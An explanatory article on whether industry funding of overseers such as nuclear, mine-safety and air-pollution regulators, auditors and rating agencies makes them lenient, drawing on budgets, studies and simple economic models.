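# Industry Funding of Regulators and Evaluators and Its Effect on Leniency

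## What does it mean for an overseer to be paid by the industry it oversees?

Industry funding is money or in-kind support that an overseer receives from the firms it oversees. Many overseers depend on it, including nuclear and bank regulators, drug agencies, private safety inspectors, credit-rating agencies, financial auditors, and more recently some of the organisations that test artificial intelligence systems. The worry is that overseers will be lenient with the firms that fund them. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how the money gets from the firms to the overseer.

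Two American safety agencies are near opposite ends of the range of industry funding. The Mine Safety and Health Administration must inspect every active underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. For fiscal 2026 it received $387.8 million from general tax revenue, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. It collects about $3.2 million itself, less than 1 percent of its resources, from certifying mining equipment and running a training academy.

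The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, has a budget of $971.5 million for fiscal year 2026. By law it must recover nearly all of that from the firms it regulates, apart from the cost of certain excluded activities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the amount to be recovered at $818.8 million, made up of $630.6 million in annual fees and $188.2 million for particular services, billed at a standard rate of $337 per staff hour. Unlike a mining company, which pays nothing for an inspector's visit, a reactor's owner pays for the visit by the hour and also owes an annual fee of about $5.55 million.

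### Six forms of funding and four questions

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency from general taxation. Appropriations fund the mine inspectors. A levy is a compulsory periodic charge on all firms in a regulated industry, at a level set by rule. The nuclear agency's annual fee is a levy, and so is the charge that bankers call an assessment. A user fee is a charge on one firm for one regulatory service, such as reviewing an application.

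American officials tend to call both kinds of charge "user fees". GAO, the US Congress's auditor, uses the term this way in *Federal User Fees* (2015), as does ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, in a 2023 recommendation. But the two deserve separate names, because a user fee is charged for a particular transaction, while a levy is due whatever the agency decides about the firm that year.

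Private overseers mostly work under client-pays, where the inspected firm chooses and pays its inspector. For credit ratings the term is issuer-pays, since the company that issues a bond buys the rating. Other funding is voluntary. A company may give a grant to an outside evaluator, and even governments accept gifts, which have their own category in the US budget volume *Analytical Perspectives* for fiscal 2022. Support can also be non-cash. Congress allows the Secretary of Labor to accept land, buildings and equipment from private sources for mine safety work, and an evaluator may depend on a firm for staff time or for access to what it is evaluating.

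These arrangements are easier to tell apart by four features than by their names: whether payment is compulsory, who sets the amount, who chooses the overseer, and whether the overseer can lose the money by being strict.

| Form | Compulsory for the firm? | Who sets the amount? | Who chooses the overseer? | Can strictness cost the overseer money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | No direct charge | Legislature | Law | Yes, if politicians cut the budget |
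| Levy | Yes | Legislature or agency | Usually law | Only if firms shrink, close or move to another regulator |
| User fee | Yes, for anyone who wants the service | Legislature or agency | Usually law | Yes, if applications fall or later fees depend on approval |
| Client-pays | Often, but not to any one inspector | Firm and inspector, by bargaining | The firm | Yes, the client can leave |
| Voluntary grant | No | Donor | Usually the donor | Yes, the donor can stop |
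| Support in kind | Usually not | Provider | Usually the provider | Yes, the provider can withdraw it |

The last column matters most, and what the funding is called is a poor guide to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission depends heavily on industry money, yet it would lose very little by shutting a reactor. It divides the total annual fees it must collect from operating plants, $527.6 million for 2026, by the number of plants, currently 95. If one closed, each of the remaining 94 would owe about $59,000 more, other things equal, and the agency would still collect the same total. No single licensee therefore has much financial leverage over the agency, though the industry as a whole may still have some through Congress.

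The US Patent and Trademark Office keeps its application fees low and relies more on fees that inventors pay after it grants a patent (Lietzan 2023, *User Fee Programs*, a draft study for the Administrative Conference of the United States). When the office refuses an application, it gives up that later income.

Some agencies cannot spend the fees they collect from industry, so they have little budgetary reason to please the payers. For years the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the American stock market, collected more in transaction fees than Congress let it use. By the end of fiscal 2014 it had a balance of $6.6 billion that it could not spend without further action by Congress. Environmental officials told GAO that their vehicle and engine certification programme ran on appropriations, while the fees manufacturers paid for certification accumulated in a separate fund.

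Tax money doesn't free an overseer from pressure either. The OECD's *Equipping Agile and Autonomous Regulators* describes the budget decision as a "pinch-point", when outsiders can most easily pressure a regulator, and 90 percent of the regulators in its survey face that decision every year. The OECD also warns that governments can cut a regulator's budget in response to an unpopular decision. The White House asked Congress to cut the mine inspectors' appropriation to $348.2 million for 2026. Congress refused, and the White House has requested the same figure for 2027.

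### Why governments charge the industry

Part of the case for industry funding is about who ought to pay. *Economics of Federal User Fees* (Austin, 2019), a paper for members of Congress, starts from what economists call the benefit principle, that those who enjoy a public service should pay for it. It also draws on the argument for taxing pollution, that charging for an activity that harms third parties makes those responsible take account of the harm. Reactors create the need for reactor inspectors, so on this view reactor owners, not the public, should pay for the inspectors.

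That reasoning is weaker when firms cannot decline the regulator's service. By charging for something people can decline, such as a laboratory test they could buy elsewhere, the government learns how much of it they want. But a meat plant that cannot ship across state lines without federal inspection will buy the inspection at almost any price. Lietzan therefore doubts that the efficiency argument applies to compulsory reviews, and thinks it fails for periodic charges that support regulation in general. Agency officials also told GAO that firms often pass the charge on to their customers.

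The fiscal argument for industry funding is stronger. Industry funding saves taxpayers money, or lets an agency do work that a legislature would not otherwise pay for. Austin notes that proposals to raise fees can also meet less resistance than proposals to raise the same sum in taxes. However, the federal budget volume *Analytical Perspectives* for fiscal 2023 treats regulatory fees as much closer to taxes than to prices, because firms have no choice about paying them. U.S. federal user fees of all kinds, including sales such as postage stamps, brought in $571.6 billion in fiscal 2022, more than three times the amount twenty years earlier.

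The evidence is mixed on whether industry funding is steady. Regular collections from a whole industry provide predictable income. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, told GAO that annual charges on existing drugs and factories were more predictable than fees on new applications. But fee income can fall in a recession, just when a regulator may have more to do. In the OECD survey, regulators funded by fees named a downturn in their sector as the main threat to their funding, while those funded by the national budget worried about governments moving the money elsewhere.

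That survey, which the OECD ran in January 2021, covers 57 regulators of energy, communications, transport and water in 31 countries. Half are funded by fees alone, 28 percent by the national budget alone and 22 percent by a mixture. Most of the fees are levies in the sense used here, periodic charges based on a firm's revenue or level of activity; only 19 percent of the fee-funded regulators charge for specific tasks. Among the fee-funded regulators, 43 percent set the fee level themselves and another 45 percent propose it to a minister or parliament.

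Regulators with mixed funding were the most likely to report too little money, with 41 percent saying they had lacked sufficient funds over the previous five years. Under each type of funding, though, a majority reported having enough. The OECD warns that the correlation between mixed funding and shortfalls need not be causal, and its figures by sector show why. About 35 percent of transport regulators reported a shortfall, compared with 8 percent of energy regulators. Transport is the sector where national budgets most often provide the funding, and the pandemic had just disrupted it. The survey also covered only regulators' reports about their own budgets, not how strictly they regulated.

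### What counts as leniency

Leniency means fewer or milder findings, penalties or refusals than an overseer without the financial tie would issue on the same facts. An agency that misses violations because it has too few inspectors, or because a minister told it to back off, is not lenient in this sense if it would also have missed them without the tie.

Regulatory capture is a related but different idea. It means steering a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. GAO defines it in stronger terms, as the industry coming to dominate the agency. Capture can happen without fees, through jobs, lobbying or friendship, and it can even make a regulator harsher if established firms want it to keep newcomers out. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) points out that governments, politicians and consumer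 groups also have strong reasons to influence a regulator's decisions. Even the appearance of capture can damage public confidence, and The Regulatory Review's *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (2024) suggests that this damage may be reason enough not to charge a fee.

Researchers can't observe leniency directly, so they rely on indirect measures. The number of inspections shows effort, but it depends on the budget. Violations per inspection are a closer measure, but a low count can mean that firms are careful or that inspectors don't look hard. Penalties are more informative when two overseers face the same kind of violation, which they seldom do. Approval rates depend on who applies. Ratings are easier to check, because two agencies often rate the same bond, and researchers can see years later whether it defaulted. The public ultimately cares about harms such as defaults, accidents,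 bank failures, and drugs withdrawn as unsafe, but these are slow to appear and have many causes besides a lenient overseer.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

The obvious test would be to compare agencies that live on fees with agencies that live on taxes. A little notation shows what goes wrong. Let *Y*₁ be the number of violations an overseer would record at a given firm if the industry paid it, and *Y*₀ the number it would record at the same firm if taxpayers did. Leniency at that firm is *Y*₀ − *Y*₁, and nobody ever sees both numbers. What a researcher sees is *Y*₀ at one set of firms and *Y*₁ at another:

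observed gap = leniency + difference in *Y*₀ between the two sets of firms

Suppose tax-funded inspectors record six violations per visit and fee-funded inspectors record two. If tax-funded inspectors would have recorded only three per visit at the firms the fee-funded inspectors visited, then leniency accounts for one violation of the four-violation gap, and differences between the firms account for the other three.

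That second term is rarely zero. Mines and reactors differ in nearly everything an inspector might record. Agencies' budgets differ too, and GAO observes that the total an agency collects in fees can determine how much regulating it does. A well-funded agency may inspect more, find more violations and issue more fines even if industry funding makes each decision a little more lenient, so a raw comparison can hide leniency as easily as it can suggest leniency that isn't there.

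How a regulator is funded is also a political choice. In April 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, again asked Congress to let it charge fees on transactions. Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026) reports that the proposal had failed to persuade lawmakers before. Legislators who favor an industry might keep its regulator on a small appropriation, or they might prefer fees because they expect the payers to gain influence over the regulator. Those politics could affect enforcement directly, and a researcher would then wrongly attribute the effect to the funding method.

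Politics can change the usual measures of leniency without any change in funding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the tax-funded inspector of American workplaces, carried out 23,531 inspections between April and September 2025, 21.5 percent fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to Stone Update's *Slower Pace Seen in OSHA Inspections*. Findings of "willful" violations, which are among the most heavily penalised, fell by 42 percent. Federal politics also affected the fee-funded nuclear regulator, whose 2026 budget assumes about 121 fewer full-time posts in direct regulatory work, mainly because of a federal resignation programme.

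A natural experiment gets closer to an answer. In one, an event outside the overseer's control changes one group's funding but not a similar group's, or raises the stakes for some decisions but not others. Researchers can then compare how much each group changed, which removes any fixed difference between them. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which no data can fully prove.

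The patent office offers something close to this within a single agency. Lietzan describes a study by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, who found that the office's fee schedule biased it towards granting patents. The bias was stronger for large applicants and in technologies where owners tend to keep paying renewal fees. It was also stronger when the office showed signs of being short of money. Better applications might explain the differences between applicants and technologies, but there is no obvious reason why the quality of inventions should vary with the office's finances. This is much better evidence than a comparison of two agencies, though it still falls short of random assignment. A bias towards granting also does not by itself show that the public lost, since it could offset an earlier bias the other way.

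A randomised trial goes further by assigning overseers to payment rules at random. With enough overseers, the groups have similar industries, budgets and politics on average, and the second term in the equation shrinks towards zero. Legislatures are unlikely to choose a nuclear regulator's funding at random, so trials suit private inspectors, who are numerous and whose terms of payment are easier to change. Even then, a trial that changes who pays the inspector, how much, and who chooses the inspector all at once can measure only the combined effect of those changes.

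## Why might industry money make an overseer lenient, and why might it not?

Industry money could make an overseer lenient in several ways, some of which depend on a firm being able to take its business elsewhere. A public agency that no firm can leave may still worry about losing its fees. An overseer may also unknowingly go easy on a firm that pays it.

### Losing the client

Publicly traded American companies must have an outside auditor check their accounts. The companies hire and pay the auditor and can fire it, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* pointed out. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that clients are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. Some public agencies face a similar threat, because American banks can change supervisors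 by changing their charter.

Suppose an auditor earns a margin of 30 a year from a client, in thousands of dollars, and expects to keep the client for five more years. The account is then worth 150. The auditor finds a serious misstatement. An adverse report would raise the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, so honesty costs 0.4 × 150 = 60 on average. A false report has a 5 percent chance of bringing a penalty of 500, so it costs 25. An auditor who cared only about money would sign the false report and come out 35 ahead. More generally, a false report pays when

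added chance of dismissal × yearly margin × years left > chance of penalty × size of penalty

Now suppose the client cannot dismiss the auditor during those five years. An honest report then costs the auditor nothing and a false one still costs 25, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly, even though the client pays the same amount as before.

Checking reports more often has the same effect. At a 12 percent chance of a penalty, an honest report and a false one cost the same, and at 20 percent the false report costs 100. If the chance stayed at 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 1,200 for the honest report to cost less. An honest report also costs less when less time is left. With two years to go it costs 24, slightly less than a false report, but with three it costs 36.

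Some business practices give an auditor more to lose by being honest. Auditors sometimes "low-ball", offering a low initial price in the hope of charging more later or selling the client other services. By 1999, those other services made up 66 percent of the major accounting firms' revenues and 70 percent of their profits. If the client in the example also bought consulting with a margin of 60 a year, honesty would cost the auditor 180 instead of 60. But studies disagree about whether consulting fees biased audits.

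Large audit firms should be harder for clients to pressure, since no single client matters much to them, but research on firm size has been inconclusive. Moore and colleagues suggest that size might not help because a partner's career can depend on one account even when the firm's survival doesn't. They acknowledge that the evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors damages audits is only indirect.

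### How lenient inspectors win the business

Leniency can spread through a market even if no inspector gives in to a client. Suppose a hundred firms are split evenly between a strict inspector and a lenient one. Each year a fifth of the strict inspector's clients move to the lenient one, and nobody moves the other way. After five years the strict inspector has about 16 clients and the lenient one has 84. Neither inspector has changed standards, and both may be sincere, but the average firm now gets a much more lenient inspection. Bond issuers have a similar effect when they choose the most favourable of several rating agencies.

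Penalties for dishonesty would do little to prevent this, because nobody has lied. Barring firms from choosing their inspectors would stop it, even if the firms still paid for the inspections.

### Renewals and service targets

A public agency with no rival can't lose a firm in this way, but it can lose the fee. Congress has made some agencies' fees permanent and set others to expire unless it reauthorises them, according to ACUS, and payers were deeply involved in drafting some of the fee laws. When a fee is due to expire, firms can support renewal, oppose it, or ask for something in return for their support. An agency that would have to dismiss a third of its staff if the fee lapsed has good reason to keep those firms satisfied. Since the firms bargain as a group, this would probably soften general policy more than the treatment of any one firm.

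The threat is weaker when firms need the agency's service. A drug company waiting for approval would also suffer if the reviewers lost their jobs.

In return for a fee, the industry usually wants better service, above all speed. Marette (2007) notes in *The Financing of Safety Controls* that in 2007 the Food and Drug Administration proposed raising drug companies' annual fees by 29 percent, partly to improve safety oversight and partly to shorten approval times. A deadline will favour the applicant if refusals take longer to justify than approvals, or if firms contest them. It doesn't always do so, because a reviewer who runs out of time can refuse. Managers may also move staff from work that has no target, such as watching products already on sale, to work that has one.

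A legislature could attach the same deadline to tax money, and any rushed reviews would then result from the deadline rather than from industry payment. If the fee pays for enough extra reviewers, they may meet the deadline without rushing.

### Bias that the overseer doesn't notice

The auditor in the example knows that the report is false. Moore and colleagues think such deliberate corruption is the exception. They argue that most professionals give in to "moral seduction", a gradual build-up of pressures that slants their conclusions without their noticing. People scrutinise evidence more harshly when they dislike the conclusion it supports. They are also readier to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject accounts that the client has prepared.

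The bias can grow gradually. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that this is how the audit firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In their account, the auditor first allows an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will correct the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year both are covering it up. Andersen had an internal group to uphold its standards, but senior management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

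Laboratory evidence supports the claim that such bias is sincere. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. But if affiliation alone can bias people, a tax-funded inspector who spends every working day at one company could develop the same bias, and ending industry funding would remove only part of the problem.

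Unconscious bias also changes which remedies should work. Tripling the penalty in the example to 1,500 would make a calculating auditor honest, but it would have little effect on an auditor who sincerely thinks the accounts are fair. Moore and colleagues instead propose that a client hire an audit firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no power to dismiss it, and then change firms. They are sceptical of disclosure, because advisers may give more biased advice once the recipient knows about the conflict of interest.

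Nelson, a critic of the paper, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson's caution was reasonable because the evidence from real audits was indirect. But if the bias is unconscious, nobody will find a written admission of it. At hearings in 2000, an accountants' representative told the Securities and Exchange Commission, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", and probably meant it. The lack of admissions also makes the theory hard to refute from case files, so the better test is to change the terms of payment and see whether the findings change.

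### Why industry money might do no harm

A compulsory levy such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual fee has the same effect as the ban on dismissal in the auditor example. The firm still pays, but the overseer loses almost nothing by being strict.

Fees can also pay for enforcement that taxpayers won't fund. Marette cites a figure of only 50 inspectors for the 15,500 American sites in the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for hazardous chemicals, or 310 sites per inspector. Marette estimates that in France, a fee for the extra inspectors needed at high-risk plants would take less than 1 percent of the annual profits of firms with many such plants.

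Industry fees could pay for enough extra inspectors to more than make up for some leniency. In Marette's model, a firm that can afford the penalty complies if the chance of inspection times the penalty is at least the cost of complying. For example, if compliance costs 10 and the penalty is 100, a strict tax-funded agency that inspects 8 percent of plants threatens an expected penalty of 8, so firms cheat. A fee-funded agency that inspects 16 percent of plants but overlooks one violation in four threatens an expected penalty of 12, so firms comply and the public is better protected.

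Funding a regulator through appropriations does not keep industry money out either. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could spend only what Congress allowed, proposed strict limits on the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients. Moore and colleagues report that 46 members of Congress called or wrote to its chairman, Arthur Levitt, to question the plan, and some threatened to withdraw the agency's funding. The big accounting firms and their trade association put more than $38 million into politics between 1989 and 2001. Levitt settled for a weaker rule that relied largely on disclosure, and later called backing down the biggest mistake of his tenure.

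Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry that wants favourable regulation must supply a political party with votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. On this view the agency's own budget is secondary, and commissioners will serve the industry until someone changes their political support and rewards them for something else. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and a later essay in ProMarket faults it for overclaiming that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. That criticism does not refute his narrower point about money. The Academy for Educational Development (2013) gave appropriations only a "moderate" score for independence, the same as levies, in a purely illustrative chart.

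### Does reputation punish leniency?

Auditors have a reason to protect their reputation, because an audit that nobody believes is worthless. If a false report in the auditor example also carries a 5 percent chance of losing other business worth 1,000, its expected cost rises to 75, more than the 60 that honesty costs. Moore and colleagues doubt that this is enough in practice, since the possible disgrace is distant while the loss of the client is immediate. Arthur Andersen is evidence for both sides. Its failures at Enron destroyed it, which shows that the market can punish an auditor severely, but that prospect had not stopped it from signing off on Enron's accounts.

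Concern for reputation can even make a regulator more lenient. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who receives no money from the firm and wants both to make good decisions and to look competent. The firm knows its own costs best, so it can publicise a decision that was wrongly tough and keep quiet about one that was wrongly generous. Less able regulators therefore make generous decisions to avoid having their mistakes exposed.

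Leaver tested whether bribery or fear of criticism better explained leniency in the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices. These commissions can open a review to cut a utility's prices when its costs fall. If utilities were buying off commissioners, longer terms of office should have meant fewer such reviews, because a commissioner with a longer term is cheaper to bribe. If commissioners feared criticism, longer terms should have meant more reviews. The data supported fear of criticism. Where operating expenses were lowest, a review was about 12 percentage points more likely under six-year terms than five-year terms, while there was no difference where expenses were highest. Each extra year in the length of a term was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. Leaver compared terms of office, not sources of funding, so the results don't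 show that fees are harmless, but they do show that leniency is poor evidence of payment.

### The benefits of a close relationship

Reiss argues in *The Benefits of Capture* (2012) that closeness between a regulator and an industry is not a fault in itself. Firms have information that nobody else has, and they are more likely to share it with a friendly regulator. They can also warn it of unintended consequences. Voluntary compliance is also cheaper than enforcement.

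Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air safety, has waived sanctions for airlines and staff who report safety problems, with narrow exceptions such as criminal behaviour. One study counted about 900,000 reports. A researcher who measured leniency by penalties would count every waiver as leniency, although the reports may have made flying safer. Fatal accidents had become much rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss does not claim that the reports caused the decline.

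In a counterexample from the same agency, an inspector apparently warned of fatigue cracks in Southwest Airlines planes in 2003, but nothing happened because a supervising inspector was close to the airline's management. Agency staff let the airline fly problematic aircraft and told it about inspections in advance. At the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from oil and gas companies, investigators found that staff had accepted gifts and abused alcohol and drugs at industry parties.

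Reiss concludes that it is an empirical question when closeness between regulators and industry helps and when it harms. That seems right, but it supports contact more than payment. A regulator doesn't need to take firms' money to promise them confidentiality when they report problems. A client that can dismiss its inspector may also disclose fewer problems, because it has little to gain by mentioning them.

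### What the formal models say about money

Economists have also modelled how to pay for inspection. Marette and Crespi (2005), in *The Financing of Regulatory Agencies*, look for the best mix of taxes, industry fees and penalties. If some firms will cheat, penalties should cover the agency's costs, with other money added as monitoring grows more expensive. If all firms comply there are no penalties to collect, and a fee per firm is best, topped up by a lump-sum tax as monitoring costs rise. Marette's later model makes the budget explicit:

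penalties + (number of firms × fee) + tax = number of inspections × cost of each

Suppose 100 firms all comply and the agency makes 20 inspections at 50 each, for a total cost of 1,000. A fee of 10 per firm would cover this, as would a fee of 6 per firm plus 400 from taxpayers.

The right mix of fees and taxes also depends on competition. With a fixed number of firms, Marette finds that the regulator should inspect only some of them and often combine a fee with a tax. When firms can enter and leave freely, it should inspect all of them and rely on the fee alone, because competition drives honest firms' profits to zero and any chance of escaping inspection would make cheating worthwhile. The model shows who should pay an honest regulator. It cannot show whether payment makes a regulator less honest, because it assumes that the regulator maximises public welfare and detects every violation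 at the plants it inspects.

An agency that depends on fines might be too harsh rather than too lenient, because it gains by finding violations, including doubtful ones. Greve (2016), in *Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government*, writes that American agencies rely to an unprecedented extent on money that Congress did not appropriate, and that part of this money comes from settlements with private parties.

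*Regulatory Finance in Alternative Models of Regulation* adds the regulator's own costs to the theory of regulation, comparing appropriations from general funds with special charges on the regulated activity. When the charge rises with output, a safety rule can reduce the regulator's own revenue. For example, a regulator that receives $1 a ton from an industry producing 100 million tons loses $5 million if a rule cuts output by 5 percent, even if no firm has threatened it. The regulator avoids this loss if it is funded by general taxation or by a levy that is reset every year to recover a fixed total.

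*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) drops the assumption that the agency is honest. In its model, Congress relies on an agency to find out whether a firm's costs are low, and the firm profits if the agency hides that they are. The firm can reward officials by, for example, offering them future jobs or not criticising them in public, but these rewards cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. If the firm would gain $10 million from concealment and must spend $4 to give officials $1 of benefit, it can offer them at most $2.5 million of benefit. To prevent concealment, Congress must pay the agency at least $2.5 million more for revealing the truth, or reduce what the firm stands to gain.

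In this model, money influences the agency through the difference between its income when it reveals the truth and its income when it hides it. A levy paid either way doesn't affect that difference, but a fee that the client can withdraw does. Such a fee also gives the client a cheap and legal way to reward silence.

### What the evidence can test

These explanations predict leniency in different places, and different changes should reduce it.

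| Explanation | Where leniency should be greatest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the payer | Valuable clients with another overseer to go to | A fixed term without dismissal, or more checks on reports |
| Lenient inspectors win business | Markets in which firms choose their inspector | Assigning inspectors to firms |
| Bargaining over renewal | The whole industry, shortly before a fee expires | A permanent fee |
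| Service targets | Decisions made close to a deadline | More time or more staff, whoever pays |
| Unconscious bias | Long relationships and ambiguous facts | Less contact with the firm; larger penalties would do little |
| Political pressure or fear of criticism | Industries with influential friends or loud complaints, even under tax funding | Protection from that pressure, not a new source of money |

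If the main effect of fees is to pay for more staff, fee-funded agencies should inspect more often and accidents should fall, even if the average penalty falls too. If Reiss is right about a particular agency, its penalties and accidents should both fall, whereas under harmful capture only penalties would fall.

Calculation and unconscious bias are the hardest explanations for leniency to tell apart, because both predict that an auditor will favour a long-standing client. A fixed term during which the client cannot dismiss the auditor helps to separate them. An auditor who was lenient in order to keep the client should become stricter straight away, while one who has come to see the accounts as the client does may go on approving them.

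## Do environmental agencies that live on industry fees enforce less?

Nobody appears to have tested whether American air-pollution agencies that depend more on emissions fees inspect less or impose smaller penalties. Many of these agencies charge factories and power plants for each ton of pollution they emit, so an agency loses income when it makes a plant cut its emissions. This seems to give it a financial reason to be lenient. There is good evidence that the fees often fail to cover the agencies' costs, and some evidence that political influence reduces penalties, but neither finding shows that industry funding makes an agency lenient.

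### How air-pollution fees work

Title V of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, requires large polluters such as refineries and power plants to hold an operating permit. The permit lists every air-quality rule that applies to the facility, adds monitoring and reporting duties, and must be renewed every five years. State and local agencies issue most of the permits and check compliance, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supervises them. Title V covered 12,726 facilities in September 2020, according to *EPA's Title V Program Needs to Address Ongoing Fee Issues* (2022), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

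The federal rule *Fee determination and certification* (eCFR) requires each state to collect enough from permitted facilities to cover the direct and indirect costs of its permit programme. The state may spend the fees only on that programme. It can charge by the ton, by the application, by the hour, or in some combination.

The EPA judges whether a state collects enough in fees against a benchmark called the presumptive minimum, which began at $25 per ton of regulated pollutants and rises with consumer prices. *Calculation of the Part 70 Presumptive Minimum Fee* (Sugerik, 2025) lists it as $65.38 per ton for the year to August 2026. If a state's facilities emit 50,000 chargeable tons, the EPA will normally presume that about $3.3 million a year is enough. A state may collect less if it shows through detailed accounts that the smaller sum covers its costs. The EPA can also demand accounts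 from a state that meets the benchmark if the agency seriously doubts that the money is sufficient.

Title V fees pay for writing permits, monitoring the air and checking that facilities comply with them. The fees need not cover court costs or other costs of an enforcement action, so a state generally has to find other money to prosecute a polluter. A shortage of fees should therefore affect inspections more directly than penalties.

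### Why income falls as the air gets cleaner

The Inspector General gives the example of a facility that emits 2,500 tons a year and pays a fee of $53 per ton, or $132,500. If the agency makes the facility cut 1,000 tons, the payment falls to $79,500. The agency still has to inspect the facility and renew its permit, and it would need to charge about $88 per ton to collect the original amount.

The incentive to be lenient in any single decision is weak, though. A violation that adds 50 tons to a plant's emissions brings the agency $2,650 a year in fees at that rate, and the inspector who finds it loses nothing personally. The agency's loss becomes serious when emissions fall across a whole state.

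Where fees are capped, an agency has little revenue to lose by making its biggest payers cleaner, but a lot to lose if they shut down. The federal rule lets states exclude from the fee a facility's emissions of any pollutant above 4,000 tons a year. In a state that caps its fee this way, a power plant that cuts its sulphur dioxide from 9,000 tons to 5,000 pays the same fee, but one that closes pays nothing. Illinois, which capped the fee at $294,000 per facility, lost that amount for each of several large coal plants that stopped operating.

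Mississippi has published its rates, tonnage and revenue since 1996, so its records show how the decline happens over a longer period. The figures below come from the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *State Fiscal Year 2027 Title V Program Resource Needs and Fee Recommendation* (2025). Revenue does not exactly equal the rate times the tonnage because it can include late payments and penalties.

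| Fiscal year | Fee per ton | Billable tons | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $16 | 237,408 | $3.74 million |
| 2010 | $36 | 137,362 | $5.02 million |
| 2017 | $47 | 106,132 | $4.99 million |
| 2023 | $46 | 92,000 | $4.27 million |

Between 2010 and 2017 Mississippi raised its rate by almost a third, which was just enough to keep revenue level. Over the next six years the rate hardly changed, tonnage fell by 13 percent, and revenue fell by 14 percent. If the state had still charged $16 in 2023, it would have collected about $1.5 million.

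Mississippi has since added an annual charge of $1,500, $4,000 or $10,000 per facility, depending on how many federal air standards apply. The state expected this charge to bring in about 27 percent of its Title V revenue in fiscal 2026. A plant that cuts its emissions still owes this part of the fee.

Rhode Island removes the problem almost entirely. Rhode Island DEM's *Fixed Fees and Dollar per Ton Fees for FY2027 Preliminary Determination* (2026) starts from the amount the programme needs and works backwards to the rate:

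fee per ton = money needed ÷ (10 × number of small facilities + tons from the others)

Small facilities, which emit less than 10 tons a year, each pay as if they had emitted 10. For fiscal 2027 the state needed $651,183. It had two small facilities and 2,058.56 tons from the rest, so the fee came to $313.29 per ton. If the larger facilities halved their emissions, the fee would rise to about $621 and the state would still collect $651,183. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual fee works the same way.

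Under the formula, Rhode Island's fee is nearly five times the federal benchmark, and a plant that keeps polluting at the same rate while its neighbours clean up will pay more each year. Few states could easily pass such increases.

### What the Inspector General found

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced EPA Oversight Needed to Address Risks* (2014) surveyed nine of the largest permitting agencies, which together oversaw 45 percent of the country's Title V permits. From 2008 to 2012 the nine agencies spent $672 million on their Title V programmes and collected $603 million in fees, a shortfall of $69 million. Expenses exceeded revenue in 28 of the 45 agency-years.

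Fees covered about 54 percent of Title V costs in Louisiana, 56 percent in New York and 90 percent in Illinois, and they fell short every year in all three states. In Florida and the Los Angeles area, fees exceeded costs in four years out of five. The Los Angeles agency was the only one of the nine that did not get most of its Title V revenue from emissions fees.

All nine agencies reported falling emissions. Pennsylvania's emissions halved in three years, from 1.16 million tons to 0.58 million, as coal plants closed, gas became cheaper and firms installed pollution controls. Several agencies said their workload hadn't fallen nearly as much.

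Six of the nine agencies had cut staff, and two had reduced spending on compliance and enforcement, which includes inspections and notices of violation. This is the closest the Inspector General came to connecting fees with enforcement, but the evidence is weak. The agencies supplied the figures themselves, one attributed its savings to greater efficiency, and nobody counted how many violations went unpunished as a result of the cuts.

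The 2022 report drew on 31 reviews of state and local programmes that EPA regional offices did between 2018 and 2020. Seventeen showed signs of falling fee revenue, while the other 14 programmes collected more than they spent. About 42 percent of the 31 had a backlog of permits, and about as many were short of staff. The Inspector General warned that such shortages raise the risk that facilities will break the rules, but did not measure whether they had.

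The EPA agreed with the findings and pointed out that falling fee revenue is a sign that the Clean Air Act is working. But the agencies still have to inspect the remaining facilities.

States could solve the problem by raising their fees, but politics often prevents it. Staff at several agencies told the Inspector General in 2014 that they faced political and economic pressure to limit increases. In New York, the legislature has to approve any increase. Industry is supposed to fund Title V entirely, but by March 2017 New York's programme had run up a deficit of $70.7 million, even though EPA staff described its fees as the highest in the country. The deficit included about $50 million of expenses paid mainly from general state funds.

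The EPA can in principle force a state to act by declaring its programme deficient and taking it over if the state doesn't fix the problem. Regional officials were reluctant to start that process because they lacked the staff to run a large state's programme. One manager feared that states that didn't want to drive businesses away would hand their programmes back.

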